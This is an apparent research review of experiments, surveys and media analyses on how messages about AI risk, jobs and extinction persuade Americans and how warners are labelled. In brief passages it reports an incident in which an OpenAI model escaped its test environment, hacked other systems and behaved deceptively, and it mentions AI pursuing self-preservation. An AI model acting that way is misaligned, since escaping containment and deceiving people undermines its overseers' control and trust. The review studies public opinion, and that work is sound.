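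They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and compared them using maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. Each participant therefore saw each message about three times on average, each time alongside different messages. The method stops people from calling everything "very important", as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

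Jobs scored highest of the six themes. Children's safety also did very well, and its three messages scored more consistently than those on any other theme. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality, mental health and extinction did badly. Extinction came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

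This kind of ranking cannot show that a message fails. Suppose that reading about jobs would lead 6% of people to sign a petition, and reading about extinction would lead 5% to sign. Nearly everyone might still pick jobs as more compelling, and extinction would rank last despite working almost as well. The test also had no control group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether even the jobs messages would change what people do.

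The results for themes also depend heavily on individual messages. One message about mental health, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality, scored badly enough to lower the whole theme's average. The other two messages on that theme averaged zero, meaning people picked them as best about as often as worst. The extinction theme also had only three messages, so better writing might have improved its result.

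Trippenbach and colleagues expected the extinction message to do badly. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond weakly to dangers unlike anything in their own lives, though they acknowledge having no direct evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. They also describe themselves as members of the AI safety community who took action because of early warnings of mortal danger. Their finding therefore doesn't suit their own tastes, which makes it somewhat more believable.

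Their focus groups also complicate the result on jobs, the most compelling of the 18 messages. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The message could therefore lead people to take a class rather than contact their representative.

The FrameWorks Institute is a nonprofit that advises advocacy groups on communication. Its toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) rejects both "techno-optimism" and "techno-dystopia" and advises progressive movements to talk about power, bias and regulation. The toolkit's evidence comes from the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) and its methods supplement, which mentions project partners but names no funder.

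The institute surveyed 7,867 Americans from opt-in panels in three waves. It published the results in 2026 but dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, before or soon after ChatGPT's release. Each participant read one randomly assigned short message, except for a control group that read none. The messages were about what AI is or how it causes bias and other social harm, and none mentioned extinction. Explaining that people are involved at every stage of building AI reduced agreement that AI does not need humans by 4 to 6%, depending on the version. Comparing AI to an echo of society's biases had little effect alone, but a version that also mentioned powerful interests raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 6.5%.

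FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages against at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons. At its 5% threshold, about eight would look successful by chance. The surveys included questions about support for policies, but the supplement's charts show only effects on people's understanding of AI. These results therefore only weakly support the toolkit's claim that talking about power makes people want more regulation.

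The institute advises defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it is not conscious. According to the institute, this pushes existential fears "to the background" and lets people concentrate on what they can control. The evidence comes from a pilot survey of 250 people, 36 focus group participants and some interviews. Everyone in the pilot read some version of the definition, so there was no control group, and only 21% said it had changed their understanding of AI.

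FrameWorks regards the fear as a misconception that the definition corrects. But the camps disagree about whether people will be able to control advanced AI, and a system could escape control without being conscious. The definition may well reassure people, but that does not show they are right to be reassured.

Tests by the research firm Engagious show how easily events can undo such reassurance. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and mid-August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to scripts and turned a dial to show their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious does not name a client or say how many people took part, but it presents a "compelling narrative" in favour of safety rules as its main result.

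The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. It became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, which most participants had not heard. Engagious reports that catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

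Engagious therefore recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the incident, future catastrophe and, finally, specific laws. This order is plausible, but the tests do not show that it is best, because Engagious does not report trying any other. The second script also differed from the first in several ways, any of which may have helped. For example, it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people stupid. The firm also tested a script about AI's benefits and found that participants disbelieved many of its promises on health, food and the economy, but this tells us little about what a better script for the optimists could achieve.

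In the first round, participants supported all six proposed laws whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but more open to particular measures, which suggests that some of the Republican reluctance found in surveys is a reaction to the word "regulation".

### Who rejects the warning, and who accepts it

Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI and 26% disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people recruited through Prolific and asked them to explain their answers. Researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

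The most common objection, made in 36% of these comments, was that other problems matter more. Other objections were that AI would not cause extinction (23%), that it was not a threat yet (22%), and that it would stay under human control (about 9%). Only 3% dismissed the threat as science fiction, a reaction campaigners often fear.

The wording of the statement probably produced many of the complaints about priorities, because it placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can reject that comparison and still want AI companies to test their models. Among people who disagreed, 43% of younger people and 28% of older people mentioned other priorities, and climate change came up often. This objection resembles that of *Nature*'s editors, except that these people put problems such as climate change first, rather than AI's present harms. People do not always know why they hold an opinion,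 and they may have thought of some of these reasons only when answering the survey.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, before the audience asked its own. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which Kestin and Soares wrote themselves, reports what the audience thought of the danger before and after the event.

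The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose among seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares represent by their midpoints, and the median moved up one range from 40–60%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

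| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed most, as one would expect if the arguments themselves had an effect, because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. The fall among experts comes from two people and may be due to chance.

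This audience was very unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, and their median estimate beforehand was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The results cover only half of the about 180 people who attended. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if unimpressed people were more likely to leave or skip the second, the true effect was smaller than measured.

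The event also had no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that the observed pattern of changes is thousands of times more likely if estimates tended to rise than if rises and falls were equally likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but people may have raised their estimates because the arguments persuaded them or because they wanted to give the expected answer. An ideal comparison would randomly assign half of the audience to hear an equally good speaker argue that the danger is small.

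### Believing a message and acting on it

Messages about extinction ranked last in one test, raised people's estimates of danger in others, and were not needed to win support for regulation in another. These results can all be true because a message can be effective in different ways: people may already believe its claim before they hear it, it may persuade them, or it may move them to act. The invented figures below assume that 1,000 people read each message, and show how one message could do better on two of these measures and worse on the third.

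| Message | Believe it beforehand | Believe it afterwards | Newly persuaded | Contact a representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take jobs | 700 | 720 | 20 | 30 |
| AI could cause extinction | 300 | 400 | 100 | 15 |

More people believe the jobs message, and it produces twice as many calls and letters. The extinction message changes five times as many people's minds, partly because fewer people believed it beforehand. The jobs message is therefore the better choice for a campaign that needs to put pressure on Congress soon, and the extinction message is better for one that wants the public to understand a particular danger.

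Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about what AI might do, as did Kestin and Soares, and both found that arguments about extinction made the danger seem greater. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to predict what would move them to act, which is closer to measuring mobilisation but does not observe it. They also report that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the shares concerned about jobs and relationships. So the low rank of extinction probably does not mean that people find it absurd. They may find it credible but remote, or not know what they could do about it.

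There is another explanation for the difference between the FrameWorks and Hoes and Gilardi results. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not make people less concerned about bias, while FrameWorks reports that its definition of AI made people less afraid of extinction. The definition had this effect because it included the claim that AI lacks awareness, which contradicts a reason some people had for being afraid. Headlines about extinction do not contradict anything people believe about bias. A campaign against biased software could avoid calming fears of extinction by leaving out the claim that AI lacks awareness.

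Observing what people do would tell researchers more than asking them to predict it. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about AI's effect on jobs, read about extinction from AI, or read nothing, then count how many contact a representative in the following month. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition for responsible AI among their outcomes, but their article focuses on ratings of risk.

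Even a campaign that mobilises people may not lead to the laws its organisers want. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Age limits would protect some children but would do nothing about a model that escapes from its test environment.

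## Experiments on who is said to hold the view

Most researchers who test messages about AI vary the content of the message. To learn whether it matters if a view seems fringe or mainstream, they would have to give everyone the same warning and vary only the information about who shares it. No one appears to have published such an experiment on the warning that AI could cause human extinction. A few researchers have varied the source of other messages about AI, and many have done the same with messages about climate change and party politics.

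### Experts

The closest test on AI concerns its effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text, from either a scientist or a journalist, that either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using so much. The fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

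The positive text raised the average rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The negative text also raised support for regulating AI companies, by 7.6 points with a scientist as the source and by somewhat less with a journalist, but chance could easily explain the gap between the two sources. The source had a clear effect on only one outcome, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and one such result is not surprising among so many outcomes.

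This is weaker evidence against the value of expert backing than it seems. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers of both versions had reason to think that scientists supported the claim. A sharper test would compare a scientist with an industry lobbyist, or tell people how many scientists agree. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a preregistered American experiment that varies both the content of messages and who delivers them. The abstract gives no results, and the experiment's topics are racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, not catastrophe.

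Two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) told people that scientists agree about beneficial uses of AI. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly. People who read them thought that more scientists agreed, people who thought so had more favourable beliefs and more hope, and hopeful people were more supportive. Only the first step was tested by random assignment, because the researchers could assign messages but not hope. Someone already enthusiastic about AI might believe in the consensus and support the research because of that enthusiasm.

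There is far more evidence on climate change. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, reading once that scientists agree raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), but raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. With effects of this size, about 71% of people who read the message would score above the median of those who did not on estimates of agreement, but only about 55% would do so on belief.

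The results were similar in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, which had 10,527 participants. The standard message reduced mistakes about how far scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations and strengthened beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10. It had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made the message no more effective. This result is especially relevant to AI because the 2023 statement on extinction was about how grave the danger is.

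*Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants in total, and found no evidence for the common worry that consensus messages push conservatives the other way. Conservatives may well resent the messages, though. In the 27-country test, the messages worked better among people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists, who had more mistaken beliefs to correct.

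This is hard to apply to AI because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, while AI experts disagree about catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A campaigner can truthfully quote the 78%, while an opponent can truthfully say that experts are divided and that only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. We cannot learn from the climate experiments how each of these statements affects readers, because those experiments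 mostly test a consensus that is nearly complete.

Claims about experts may also change what people think of the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, starts from the idea that a consensus message gives people information about climate scientists' character as well as the climate. A consensus message about AI risk could make researchers seem honest for admitting the danger, or reckless for continuing to build the technology. The reckless impression is quite possible, since Americans already rate AI scientists poorly at avoiding unintended consequences.

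### Majorities

Telling people that most of the public shares a view has given less consistent results. The most encouraging come from *Mapping and Increasing Americans’ Actual and Perceived Support* (Fiore Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025), which reports eight preregistered studies with 6,464 participants. The studies covered institutions and policies that would represent and protect future generations, a topic closer to existential risk than most in this research. Supporters of both parties widely favoured such measures but vastly underestimated how many other people did. When the researchers corrected this mistake, people's own support rose.

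Climate research in the United States has found a similar effect. Truthful information about how many Americans favour climate action, and how many take it themselves, increased support for climate policy, particularly among people sceptical of the threat. But *What we think others think and do about climate change* reports that telling people the true level of public support was largely ineffective in 11 countries.

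The difference may be because people in the 11 countries had less to learn. They underestimated support for climate action by between 7.5% in Indonesia and 20.8% in Brazil, and someone who is only slightly wrong has little reason to reconsider after hearing the true figure. The only outcome that may have changed was people's willingness to express support for climate action, which rose by 0.05 standard deviations. Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts such an effect, but this one is tiny, and the range of plausible values includes zero.

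For AI, the obvious message would be that 73% of Americans are concerned that it could threaten human survival. Its effect should depend on how common people already assume that concern is. People who think most others are worried would learn nothing new, but those who think only a few eccentrics are worried might be as surprised as participants were by Fiore Law and colleagues' figures. A survey could measure these assumptions cheaply, and ought to come before any campaign based on majority opinion.

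### Parties and their leaders

Donald Trump had at different times supported both the liberal and the conservative side of the same issues, and in early 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used this in an experiment. They asked Americans about ten policies, such as a higher minimum wage. Some participants read that Trump supported the liberal position, some that he supported the conservative one, and some read nothing about him. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they had read was Trump's. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and people who called themselves conservatives were the most likely to follow him in either direction.

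The result for conservatives is the most striking, because a conservative who accepts a liberal policy after hearing that Trump likes it cannot be accepting it for being conservative. The result for people who knew little about politics is compatible with Zaller's model, because Barber and Pope gave the cue even to people who would normally have missed it. A president's attack on AI warnings could therefore eventually affect supporters who rarely read about AI the most, if it reaches them.

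More recent evidence suggests that Trump's influence goes beyond the party's. According to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, Politico and the pollster Public First randomly varied who endorsed a bill. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. His endorsement had a larger effect than those of other Republican politicians, more than twice as large on some measures, while endorsements by Democrats left his supporters largely unmoved. Nobody had to pay the taxes, so the dollar figures are best used to compare endorsers.

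People can also become less supportive of a policy when the other party backs it. In two experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement, Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, randomly varied where the parties stood. Support fell when people read that their own party opposed the agreement, and also when they read that the other party supported it. Republicans might react the same way to warnings about AI that a politician calls a Democratic cause.

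These effects should carry over to AI policy fairly well, because most people have held opinions about taxes for much longer than opinions about testing AI models, and weaker opinions are easier to change. Jacobson and colleagues observe that early AI policymaking in the United States had no established party cues, so a leader's position would have been news then. But by late 2026, many Republicans had already heard the president attack the warnings. An experiment that told them about the attack now would find a smaller effect than the attack itself had produced, because people in the control group would already know about it.

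Two studies connect AI with parties or identity, but neither tests whether it matters who is said to hold a view on AI risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which Americans read about candidates who had used AI deceptively, with the candidates' party varied at random. The experiment did not specify who was worried about AI. The study also asked participants whether the development and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately and be forbidden for the time being. In a sample of 1,477 people who felt much warmer towards Republicans than Democrats, 41% said yes, so support for a halt was evidently not limited to Democrats.

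The other is a registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, for which Wang (2026) planned to recruit 600 to 800 people. A random third would reflect on the economic group they belong to and another third on their cultural group. Everyone would then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The registration gives an end date of 1 November 2026 and contains no results. Participants are not told what a party or its leader thinks, so the trial will not show whether party cues work. It is also small. Wang calculates that it could reliably detect a difference between identity groups only if it were at least about half a standard deviation, roughly four times the average effect of consensus messages on belief.

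### A politician's statement in three countries

A much larger experiment attributed its statements to a fictitious politician with no stated party. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by the politician, or none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and made both promises. Participants could then choose one of three matching petitions to sign on Change.org, or none.

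The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene on automation and AI (64% without a statement) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition (45% without a statement) | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

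The balanced statement matters because many people in this debate claim to be moderate. It shifted opinion in the same direction as the pessimistic statement, but less. It persuaded some people that politicians should act, but made people less willing to sign anything themselves.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces polarisation, because people who read the balanced or optimistic statement and were still willing to sign a petition were more likely to choose the balanced one. The balanced statement raised that petition's share among willing signers by 6.1 points, but this figure overstates the convergence. The same statement reduced the share of all participants who would sign the optimistic petition by 3.4 points, and a rough calculation suggests that about half of the balanced petition's gain came from people no longer being willing to sign any petition. The statements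 mostly moved people who had disagreed with them beforehand, which is better evidence of convergence. For instance, the pessimistic statement made job losses a concern mainly among people who had been optimistic.

Fatigue could also explain the drop in willingness to sign. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and only 59% did so without a mistake. The comparison group had no statement and no quiz, so it may have been less tired. But readers of the pessimistic statement took a similar quiz and were still about as willing to sign as people who had read nothing.

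Left-wing and right-wing participants reacted to the statements in much the same way, and so did people in the three countries. This suggests that arguments about AI and jobs were not yet associated with a particular party in late 2024, though participants might have reacted differently if the politician had been Trump or Kamala Harris. "Politicising" here means that a politician talks about AI, which is much milder than a fight between parties. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on demand for intervention. That sample was too small to rule out a lasting change of a few points, but a single statement evidently has no large lasting effect.

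### Hostile labels and radical allies

Nobody appears to have tested how the label "doomer" affects audiences. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the label turns a conclusion drawn from evidence into a deeper property of the person. If so, people who hear the label should expect the speaker to ignore counterarguments, and should take the warning less seriously. A researcher could easily test this by giving all participants the same interview and varying only the word that the introduction uses for the speaker.

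In the nearest experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT over three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their political side, which made ChatGPT less persuasive. So attacking a source's credibility can weaken the effect of its arguments even when the audience goes on to hear them at length.

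This is better evidence about party labels than about "doomer", which names no party. The message gave people a political motive for distrust, and "doomer" would probably do so only if one side had already adopted the word.

Critics also discredit moderate campaigners by associating them with radical ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radicals hurt or help their moderate allies in two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, while the researchers varied the description of another group in the movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, support for the moderate group rose. People saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. Radical demands without radical tactics did not increase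 support.

The distinction between radical demands and radical tactics is a problem for people who hope that calls to shut down AI will make safety testing look reasonable. Organisations calling for a worldwide halt make a radical demand, but they mostly use books, petitions and lawful protest. On this evidence, they neither help moderates much nor hurt them. The compromise effect could still help safety testing, because the experiments measured support for groups rather than choices among policies.

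There are good reasons to doubt that violence such as the attacks on Sam Altman's home would make peaceful campaigners look better in the same way. Participants read about two clearly separate groups, whereas opponents of AI regulation have a strong incentive to treat an attacker and a policy researcher as one movement. In earlier work with another colleague, Feinberg and Willer also found that extreme protest reduces public support for the movement as a whole. A moderate group can therefore benefit from comparison with a radical one while their shared cause becomes less popular.

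### The best-supported cue and the missing experiment

Of the three cues, party cues have the best evidence of changing opinion. They have shifted people's positions on specific policies, even towards positions their ideology would lead them to reject. Claims about expert agreement have been tested in many more experiments, but they mainly change what people think experts believe. Claims about what the majority thinks changed opinion in some studies but largely failed to in another.

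Party experiments and consensus experiments are not quite comparable, because the former measure which policies people want and most of the latter measure what people think is true. A Republican could follow Trump in opposing a licensing law and still believe that AI might escape control, which would fit the small party gap in surveys on whether AI is risky. It is still an open question whether a party leader would influence belief in extinction risk more than a panel of scientists would.

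An experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same short warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, in one of seven versions:

- nothing about who agrees;
- most AI experts think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks;
- AI experts are divided;
- most Americans are concerned;
- Democrats are campaigning on the issue;
- President Trump rejects the warning;
- critics call people who give such warnings "doomers".

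All seven versions can be true, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone. They would need to ask separately how likely people think extinction is, whether they support a particular law, and whether they would voice their opinion among strangers. Finding out whether a cue moves one party 10 points more than the other would take roughly 780 Democrats and 780 Republicans for each version, or about 11,000 people in all, slightly fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited. The researchers should also question people again some weeks later, since the effects in that study had faded within about two months.

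## How news and social media label people who warn about AI

Researchers can find out who uses labels such as "doomer" from newspaper articles and social media posts, without questioning anyone. Most studies of these texts examine how journalists portray AI and only briefly cover how they describe the people who warn about it. The evidence from social media is more direct, but much of it comes from groups with a stake in the debate.

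### How researchers code the news

In a content analysis, researchers define categories, sort texts into them and count the results. Usually at least two people sort some of the texts separately, to check whether they apply the definitions in the same way. This is slow, so hand-sorted samples tend to be small. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) analysed 208 articles from three American newspapers. In larger studies, language models now do most of the sorting, and researchers check a sample by hand.

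For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) downloaded 31,252 online articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States and five other countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each harmful effect in a sentence and assigned it to one of seven categories of risk. This produced 36,793 summaries of harms from 12,385 articles.

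The researchers had already categorised 300 of the harms themselves, and the model's F1 score against their answers was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of a coder's assignments to a category that are correct with the share of the items belonging in that category that the coder finds.

A high score means that the model sorts texts much as the researchers would, which isn't useful if the categories are poorly defined. The score also depends on the human coders' judgements, which aren't always settled. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (2026), coders sometimes changed their judgement after reading a model's reasoning, although many of their disagreements with the model were between two plausible readings.

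### Risks, tone and speakers

The table shows the percentage of American articles reporting at least one harm that mentioned each kind of risk. Allaham and colleagues took the outlets' political leanings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Risk | All US outlets | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37 | 37 | 26 |
| Malicious use | 31 | 36 | 43 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 25 | 36 |
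| Misinformation | 20 | 22 | 21 |

Another 20% of the American articles mentioned failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes both AI escaping human control and chatbots making mistakes. Stories about loss of control therefore made up at most about a fifth of the articles, and probably far fewer. Talk of extinction did not push immediate harms out of the news in those years.

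Within this category, right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots. This fits Pew's surveys from the same period, in which Republicans were more concerned than Democrats. But Allaham and colleagues illustrated the contrast with quotations and did not measure how common it was, and only about 460 articles came from right-wing outlets.

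Right-wing outlets covered discrimination more than left-wing outlets did. They complained that ChatGPT's answers could be skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. In their coverage of malicious use, right-wing outlets also warned that the government might "make AI woke". By September 2026, critics of AI safety were also calling people who warn about AI "woke".

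American journalists may write negatively about most subjects, not just AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two language models state the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed or exploitation than those of articles from the other regions. The models also rated the tone of 4,000 articles not mainly about AI from the same outlets. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of the other North American articles and 13 to 15% of articles about AI from the other regions.

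Adjusting for tone reduced North America's lead in cautionary morals from 15 percentage points to 5. This may overcorrect, since an article can be negative because it describes a danger from AI. The simpler comparison with other news avoids this problem and suggests that North American journalists treat AI slightly more kindly than their usual subjects.

Other estimates of tone vary with the sample. JRC (2025), the European Commission's research centre, monitored news about generative AI and found mainstream media mostly positive and unverified sources more alarmist. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) reports on an analysis which found that AI news surged in 2023 and that 46% of articles on generative AI were negative. That analysis appeared in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a commentary that sorts the debate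 into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, "real, immediate societal risks", and "balanced risks", in which governments deal with existential and immediate risks together.

The Hertie School's summary gives no figure for how often each narrative appears, so the scheme does not show whether extinction dominates the news. Two of the scheme's category names also favour the positions they describe. A coder who labels one set of risks "real" and another position "balanced" has already judged the rest.

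Many of the people journalists quote on AI work in the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of those quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from early 2024 worked in commercial technology. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found that the figure was 33% of sources in British coverage from 2018, but it covered several outlets in a different country, so the two figures do not show a trend. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the commercial media-analysis firm Carma, reports that in 2025 Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage given to AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%.

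*Disappointment or hype?* found that, in the year before generative AI took off, coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. But Altman, Musk and Amodei have all warned of catastrophe. Readers have therefore often heard the warning from people who sell AI, which makes it easier to dismiss as marketing.

### Frames that nobody chose in advance

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets posted by verified accounts up to April 2023. They used a program that represents words as points in space, with words used in similar contexts close together, and then looked for clusters instead of starting from a list of categories.

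The researchers named the clusters themselves, and some names fit loosely. The words closest to a news cluster called "X-risk Campaigns" include "doomsday", "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons". The cluster probably mixes fear of extinction with the older campaign against killer robots, so a rise in it would be hard to interpret.

They also held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and found three main debates. People disagreed about whether AI should follow rules that experts write or learn from vast amounts of data, whether it is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Interviewees who discussed the morality of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, seldom both. One said that words like "catastrophic" made them "switch off completely". A single author coded all the interviews, which is common in sociology,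 so there is no measure of whether another reader would have found the same debates.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that a warning about AI can lose its call for regulation as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of stopping AI, was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. They did not measure how often warnings are shortened in this way.

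### Disputes over values and disputes over predictions

Critics of the word "doomer" complain that it turns a prediction into a trait of the person. Koçak and colleagues found that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast did mostly disagree about predictions and mechanisms when they discussed AI risk. The study covers 493 episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke the guests' remarks on AI risk into conclusions and premises, and a third combined the results. Each premise was a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement.

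The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by other speakers, most of whom had never debated each other, and had the models find where the arguments conflicted. They call a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others. The table shows the percentage of roots on each topic.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
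|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40 | 38 | 42 |
| Forecasts | 26 | 48 | 11 |
| Present facts | 19 | 8 | 7 |
| Values | 11 | 7 | 33 |

Definitions account for most of the remainder. On existential risk, forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements, while present facts made up 39% of the premises and 19% of the root disagreements.

Values mattered most in arguments about chatbots as companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds them, said on a podcast that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured reductions, but they disagreed about whether a chatbot's company can be worth as much as a person's.

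Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but it doesn't test how the models sorted disagreements into types. The share for values is the least certain, because speakers left 42% of their value judgements unstated and the models had to infer them. Two guests who both want to avoid extinction may also disagree, without saying so, about how much extinction risk a cure for cancer would justify. Fridman's guests talk for hours, largely about science and technology. Campaign speeches would probably contain more about values and less about mechanisms.

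Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts of identity. New evidence can change someone's forecast, but it is much less likely to change which side they identify with.

### Hostile labels on social media

That hardening has already happened in some online communities. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from the release of ChatGPT to June 2026. The researchers used a language model to identify toxic posts, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and checked its labels against human ones on 766 posts. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general communities about AI. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI.

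Many of those people were probably critics of AI-generated art, because one community, DefendingAIArt, supplied about 94% of the pro-AI posts that Zhang and colleagues analysed. People also join such communities to argue, so the 30% applies to dedicated opponents and supporters and is weak evidence of how ordinary users talk.

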